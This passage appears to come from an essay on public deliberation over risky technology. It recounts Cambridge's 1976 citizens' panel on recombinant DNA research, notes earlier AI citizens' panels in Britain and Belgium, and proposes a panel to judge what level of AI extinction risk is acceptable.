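Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something similar long before the council's report. Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA in 1976, and many residents didn't want biologists alone to judge whether it was safe. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After hearing from scientists on both sides for about four months, the panel unanimously recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond the federal rules, and the city council agreed.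 Residents have had no cause to regret the decision.

Public deliberations on AI have mostly dealt with questions other than what chance of extinction people would accept. The Stanford polls asked about chatbots, smart glasses and state laws. In Britain, a small People's Panel on AI met in 2023 alongside the government's AI safety summit, and Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens in 2024 to discuss AI's place in Europe. Both groups discussed AI's effects on society broadly.

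A panel on that question could hear the range of expert estimates, from 0.38% or less to well above 20%, with the reasons for each. Its members could then say how low the risk would have to be before they let a company train a much more powerful system, what benefits would change their minds, and whom they would trust to confirm that the risk was that low.
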